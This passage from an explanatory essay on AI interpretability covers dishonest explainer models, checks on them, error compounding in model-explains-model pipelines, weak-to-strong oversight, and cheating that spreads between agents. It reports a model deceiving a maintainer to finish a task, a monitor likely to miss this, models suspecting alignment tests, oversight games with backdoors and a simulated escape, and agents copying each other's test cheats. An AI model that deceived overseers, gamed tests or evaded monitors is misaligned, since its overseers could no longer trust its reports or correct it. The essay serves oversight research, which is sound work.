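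The explainer may also have a stake in the result. Developers might use the audit to decide whether to release a model, or the explainer's own score might depend on a tidy report. Choosing a weak subject removes some motives for dishonesty, but not the motive to finish the task. Mythos 5 had no apparent hostility toward the maintainer it deceived, who was in the way of its task. An explainer told to label every neuron in GPT-2 XL also has a task to finish.

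The models that are currently best at interpreting a model's activations are closely related to it and share the most training with it. This is less of a risk when the model being explained is weak, because a copy of it is unlikely to deceive anyone skilfully. The risk is greater when a frontier model explains a copy of itself, because it has the ability to mislead people and the most to gain from doing so.

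### Checks that do not rely on the explainer's word

An explainer's account of its own reasoning is a poor safeguard against motivated reasoning. Anthropic analysed a similar incident of its own and concluded that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning made its actions look justified. Other checks depend on the network rather than on the explainer's account.

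Rerunning an agent's experiments catches invented or exaggerated results and code that never worked, but not poorly chosen experiments, such as the ablation in the running-fraction network that could not have exposed a wrong description. An agent could also run ten experiments and report only the three that supported its hypothesis, so researchers need the full log, recorded by software that the agent cannot edit.

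Predictions on fresh inputs test whether a label holds beyond the evidence the explainer saw. Someone other than the explainer has to choose the inputs, or it could avoid the revealing ones. If a label gives a wrong prediction on a fraction *p* of the inputs in a test, the chance that *n* randomly chosen inputs expose it is:

chance of exposure = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If researchers test a label on 100 random inputs, they have a 63% chance of catching one that fails on 1% of inputs, but only about a 10% chance of catching one that fails on 0.1%. They would almost certainly miss a false label that fails only on a backdoor's secret trigger. Testing near misses helps if researchers can guess what the explainer might be hiding. A pub quiz would be a good test of the "exam questions and quizzes" label, because the label predicts that the neuron will fire on it and the neuron won't.

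Interventions can refute a claim about what a part of the network causes, however persuasive the explaining model's argument for it. But backup components can hide a part's real effect, and a successful intervention may fit more than one explanation, as in the dispute over changing "reward" to "penalty" in a verbalization.

Explainers from different developers are less likely to share a bias in favour of the model they are explaining, or a habit learned from one company's graders. They should work separately, without seeing each other's reports, partly because models can pick up dishonest habits from one another. One explainer may then expose a claim that another made up. Agreement between them is still weaker evidence than it appears, since they may have read the same published labels or received the same misleading excerpts. Models from different developers can also share faults. When Järviniemi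 and colleagues asked models whether the maintainer was real, every model whose answers they analysed, from both Anthropic and OpenAI, gave some invalid reasons for calling the person simulated.

All four checks start from something the explainer reported, so they can miss what it left out. An explainer could correctly describe every neuron it mentions and still omit the few that matter. Independent explainers offer some protection, because one may report what another omitted. Researchers can also plant a behaviour in the subject model and see whether the explainer finds and reports it.

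That test works only if the explainer does not recognise it. Claude models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often in the institute's challenges, but they were also much more likely to suspect an alignment test, so the institute could not tell how much of the improvement was real. An explainer might likewise faithfully report a behaviour it recognises as planted, then later omit a real one.

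## Do errors and dishonesty build up when models explain models in a chain?

A report on a whole model usually relies on many smaller explanations. One model may label thousands of neurons, a second may use the labels to describe circuits, a third may turn the descriptions into a report, and a fourth may score the report. If the label "names of US states" is wrong, a circuit description that relies on it will probably be wrong too, and the report's claim that the model favours Texan companies may also be wrong. The fourth model may miss the error because it may be relying on the same labels as evidence.

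Models can also form a chain across generations. People check a model they understand fairly well, that model helps check a stronger one, and the stronger one helps check its successor. The worst error is to approve a faulty model, because that model then helps check the next one.

### From labels to a finished account

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) presents a short pipeline for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. It starts from an attribution graph, which shows the features that contributed to one prediction and how they influenced each other. Researchers normally sort these features into groups by hand, which can take one to two hours per graph. In the pipeline, GPT-5 mini does this for about five to sixty cents. It labels each feature using the words the feature promotes and five passages that activate it, sorts the labels into groups, then merges or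 drops groups.

To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", the subject model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so a good account should include a group of features for Texas. Across 100 prompts like this, the pipeline found a group for the middle step in 97. In two of the failures, the right feature was in the graph but GPT-5 mini left it out of the groups. In the third, an earlier stage of the pipeline had cut the graph down to its most influential features, and none of those represented the middle step, so the later stages could not have recovered it.

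The 97% is encouraging, but GPT-5 mini was given the prompt and the subject's top three predictions, which were probably enough to identify Texas as the thing to look for. On arithmetic, where the intermediate steps are less obvious, the labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

Patel and colleagues tested their groups in two ways. In one test, a judge read a group's description and picked which of ten feature labels belonged to the group. In the other, the judge picked the passages that activated the group's features. When the pipeline processed all the features instead of the top 50, the label score rose from 80.8% to 93.4%, but the passage score rose only from 81.7% to 83.2%. Only the passage test uses the network's activations. The label test compares one model-written description with another, so a wrong label can fit its group perfectly.

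Longer pipelines have more places where an error can go undetected. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Claude grouped attention heads using the agent's descriptions of them, without running any new experiments, so nothing at that stage could expose a wrong description.

### The arithmetic of compounding

Suppose that a report depends on five links: a label, a group of labels, the role of a component, an account of the circuit and a conclusion about the model. Each link is right 90% of the time, errors are independent, and the report is sound only if every link is right. These numbers are illustrative, as are the others in this calculation. The chance that all five links are right is:

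0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

So a pipeline of fairly reliable steps produces a sound report only 59% of the time. Other models could check each step to reduce errors. If three checkers work independently and each misses 30% of errors, the error rate per step falls from 10% to 10% × 0.3³, or 0.27%.

That works only if the checkers miss different things. If some errors lie in a blind spot that all the checkers share, the formula becomes:

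errors left = *e* × [*b* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *c*)ᵏ]

Here *e* is the original error rate, *b* is the share of errors in the blind spot, *c* is the share of the other errors that each checker catches, and *k* is the number of checkers. If half the errors are in the blind spot, three checkers leave an error rate of about 5.1%.

| Checks on each link | Errors left per link | All five links right |
|---|---|---|
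| None | 10% | 59% |
| Three independent checkers | 0.27% | 99% |
| Three checkers with a shared blind spot | 5.1% | 77% |
| Ten checkers with the same blind spot | 5.0% | 77% |
| Three checkers with a shared blind spot, and one 70% check without it | 1.5% | 93% |

Seven more checkers of the same kind achieve almost nothing, while one check of a different kind removes most of the remaining errors.

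Models from one family probably share blind spots. *CritICL* (2026) compared the kinds of mistakes that small and large models make. When these kinds were ranked by frequency, the rankings for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-72B had a correlation of 0.79, and seven of the ten most common kinds were the same. This suggests that a larger model from the same family is a poor substitute for an independent check, though it doesn't show that the two models fail on the same questions. Models from different companies may be better, but Kim and colleagues, who compared labels from a Llama, a GPT and a Gemini model, warn that even agreement between these models may reflect shared biases.

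Real pipelines don't follow the multiplication exactly. The explainers that Khan and colleagues tested could infer a circuit's overall task from examples of its inputs and outputs, even if they had described its components wrongly. So an early error doesn't necessarily make the conclusion wrong, but a correct conclusion is poor evidence that the earlier steps were correct.

Adding steps can even improve accuracy. *Weight Oracles* (2026) trained a language model to work out what a tiny transformer would compute, given the transformer's weights. When the model had to simulate a whole MLP block in one pass, its accuracy stalled at about 45% because it had found a shortcut that let it ignore the weights. With the calculation split into explicit steps, accuracy reached 99.0%. Each step was simple and had a known right answer, which is rarely true of the steps in a report on a large model.

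### What researchers have measured

Nobody appears to have measured how errors pass from labels through explanations of circuits into a finished report. The closest experiment is in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025), which followed errors through three steps and into the subject model's predictions.

Paulo and Belrose replaced one MLP layer of Pythia-160M, a small open model, with a transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the layer's output from a few active features. A language model then wrote a short explanation of each feature. Given only the explanations and the text, Llama 3 8B predicted how strongly each feature would activate. They put these predicted activations back into Pythia and measured how well it still predicted the next token.

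They compared the altered model with versions of Pythia saved earlier in training. With the transcoder alone, it did about as well as a version trained on 25% of the data, and with every activation predicted from an explanation, it did about as well as one trained on 10–15%. Setting the layer's output to zero was only slightly worse, so the explanations together preserved very little of what the layer does.

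False alarms were the main cause. The transcoder has 32,768 features, of which 32 are active at any token. Even at 99% specificity, about 330 inactive features would be predicted active at each token, ten times the number that really are. The measured specificity was around 80%, which means about 6,500 false alarms per token. The researchers adjusted the predictions so that each feature was predicted active about as often as it should be, but this also removed many correct predictions.

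So errors can accumulate across a layer as well as along a pipeline. Labels have improved since then, but the simulation test by Tigges and colleagues scores each neuron's label separately, so it doesn't show what happens when thousands of imperfect labels are used together.

It can also be hard to find the step that went wrong. Kim and colleagues point out that a low score may mean the explainer wrote a bad label, or the sparse autoencoder produced a feature with no clear meaning. Some faults don't lower the score. An autoencoder may arbitrarily split one concept, such as mathematical terms, between two features, so that each responds to half of the terms. Each feature looks sensible alone, and a researcher notices the problem only by comparing them.

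### Why tests on the network stop the multiplication

If a model reviews a report by reading the labels the report is based on, it inherits any errors in those labels. Experiments on the network can catch these errors because their results don't depend on how many models have approved a label. For example, if a label implies that a neuron will fire on "Vermont", researchers can give the network that word and check whether it does. If they run such a test after every link in the chain, they can discard the claims that fail before the next model builds on them.

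They can also test the conclusion directly. If the conclusion is that a model favours Texan companies, they can ask the model to choose between two suppliers, then swap the suppliers' home states and ask again. Suppose the five-link pipeline is right 59% of the time, and every true conclusion passes the test but only 5% of false ones do. A conclusion that passes is then right about 97% of the time (0.59 / (0.59 + 0.41 × 0.05)). The links may still contain errors, but confidence in the conclusion no longer depends on all of them being right.

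Some pipelines already include such tests. The pipeline in *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) runs each feature on new prompts before grouping it, and excludes the feature if its role or name stays the same on fewer than 60% of them. Patel and colleagues tested their groups after forming them. Switching off the group for the middle step made the correct capital less likely, and doubling the group's activation made that capital more likely.

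*ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole process for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, from finding the important neurons to naming groups of them. Small trained Llama models and Claude Haiku 4.5 write and score the descriptions, and Claude Opus 4.6 condenses them into labels. The researchers measure the quality of each step but have no error rate for the whole pipeline.

Their interventions show why the last step needs its own test. They studied a prompt from a hurried user with five leftover pills, to which the model gave harmful medical advice in 28% of its answers. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label would suggest. Another group, labelled "medication safety deflection", contributed more in versions of the prompt that produced harmful advice less often. A judge with only that evidence would probably have accepted the label. But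 switching the group off cut harmful advice to 0%, and doubling its activation raised it to 38%, the opposite of what most readers would expect from its label.

A test on the network helps only if it could have refuted the claim. Khan and colleagues' explainers often designed tests that couldn't. If every model in a pipeline makes the same mistake in designing tests, the pipeline will again miss false claims.

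### Who explains the strongest model?

Suppose only a stronger model can explain a given model. Then GPT-4 can explain GPT-2, a stronger model has to explain GPT-4, and so on up to the strongest model, which nothing can explain. If people also trust each explainer only after a stronger one has examined it, then their trust in all the other explainers depends on the strongest one, which nobody has checked.

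The argument is valid, so avoiding its conclusion requires rejecting its premise. People could use a weaker explainer they have good reason to trust, since checking a claim often takes less ability than producing it. They could keep the gap between generations small, so that each model examines one only slightly stronger than itself. Or they could rely on tests of the network, whose results don't depend on how capable the explainer is. The good results from small trained explainers are evidence against the premise, at least for labels.

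Researchers have studied the first two ideas mostly under the name of scalable oversight, methods for letting a weaker system supervise a stronger one. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2018 proposal called recursive reward modelling, in which models that have learned to predict human preferences give feedback to other models, and more capable feedback models help train more capable systems. Burns, Engels and their colleagues tested these ideas on language tasks, chess, other games and computer code, not on interpretability, so their experiments are only indirect evidence about explanations.

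Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested whether a strong model can learn from a weak supervisor without becoming equally weak. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels, including the wrong ones. They measured success like this:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

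The ceiling is the score of the same large model after training on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered half the gap.

On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded it for confidence in its own answers. But students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people would prefer. That task is probably the closest to judging explanations, because both require an opinion about quality.

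Burns and colleagues also tried smaller steps by passing the labels through two models of intermediate size. This clearly helped in chess, where students had learned well from slightly weaker supervisors but badly from much weaker ones. It helped only a little on the language tasks and not at all with preferences, where narrowing the gap between supervisor and student had not made students learn much better.

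The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes, although larger students copied fewer. When a student was much larger than its supervisor, it often improved at first and then got worse as it learned the supervisor's errors. Stopping training at the best moment would have raised the share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks by about 15 percentage points. But finding that moment requires the correct answers, which nobody has for most parts of a real network.

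Later work has reached similar conclusions. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) shows mathematically that the weak model's quality is one of the main limits on the student's performance, and that too much training on the weak model's labels makes the student fit its errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes learning which of the weak teacher's labels to trust. It notes that confident wrong labels do the most harm on data unlike the training data, which is also where auditors most need explanations to be accurate.

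### When small steps help

A student in these experiments has no reason to resist its supervisor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied models that do. In four games, one model tries to get away with something and another, usually weaker, tries to stop it. The monitor has to identify a liar in the party game Mafia, judge a debate, spot a backdoor in code, or keep a simulated AI from escaping. Engels and colleagues gave each model Elo ratings, like those of chess players. The monitor's chance of winning is:

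1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

where *G* is the monitor's rating at the game and *H* is its opponent's. In a chain, each model that a trusted monitor has successfully overseen becomes the trusted monitor for the next, stronger model, so every step has to succeed and the chances multiply.

The researchers estimated the success rate when the final model is 400 points stronger in general ability than the first monitor, using the best number of steps for each game. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for backdoors and 9.4% for the simulated escape. Even the debate result is poor, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The rates generally fall as the gap in ability grows.

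Their formula also shows when small steps are worthwhile. Suppose, for illustration, that the final model is 800 points stronger than the first monitor, that skill at the game rises point for point with general ability, and that a monitor has a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent. A single step then succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 50% of the time, for an overall rate of 25%. With four, each succeeds 76% of the time, for an overall rate of 33%. With eight, the overall rate drops back to 27% because the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of smaller gaps. If monitors have no built-in advantage, small steps lower the overall rate, from about 1% with one step to about 0.3% with four.

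Interpretability plausibly gives the monitor such an advantage, because an examiner can ablate parts of a model, rerun it thousands of times and read its activations, while the model can do nothing comparable in return. But nobody has measured the size of this advantage for explanations.

Engels and colleagues prompted their models to act deceptively. Their calculation treats the steps as independent, though they acknowledge that real steps may affect one another. If a dishonest model passes its examination and becomes the next examiner, it may have an incentive to pass a successor with the same fault, and the later steps would then offer no protection.

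### Cheating that spreads

Dishonesty can also spread between models that work side by side. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents solved programming problems, each with one faulty test that correct code would fail. Their instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test, but the agents could report the fault. In many experiments, they could also read a shared record of their teammates' work.

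When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Among agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Catching cheats did not prevent more cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Vaid suggests that agents treat an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method that works.

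Agents that label neurons could face a similar incentive. If a neuron has no short, true description, an honest label will score badly. An agent that finds a vague wording the judge scores highly could put it in the shared database with its score, and other agents could copy the method. The judge's scoring would then spread the fault through the labels that later models rely on.

The effect may not be as strong when models explain models. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule.

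Honest agents could also limit the spread. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat, but only 12 did so after one warning from an honest agent, and two after a second. However, when the record already showed the cheat as accepted, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning. People who run a labelling pipeline should therefore flag a bad label before it passes automatic scoring.

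How one agent hands over to the next also affects how much cheating spreads. Within a single conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Using a fresh agent for each link in the chain may therefore stop much of the cheating from spreading, but any false findings in the notes would still be passed on.
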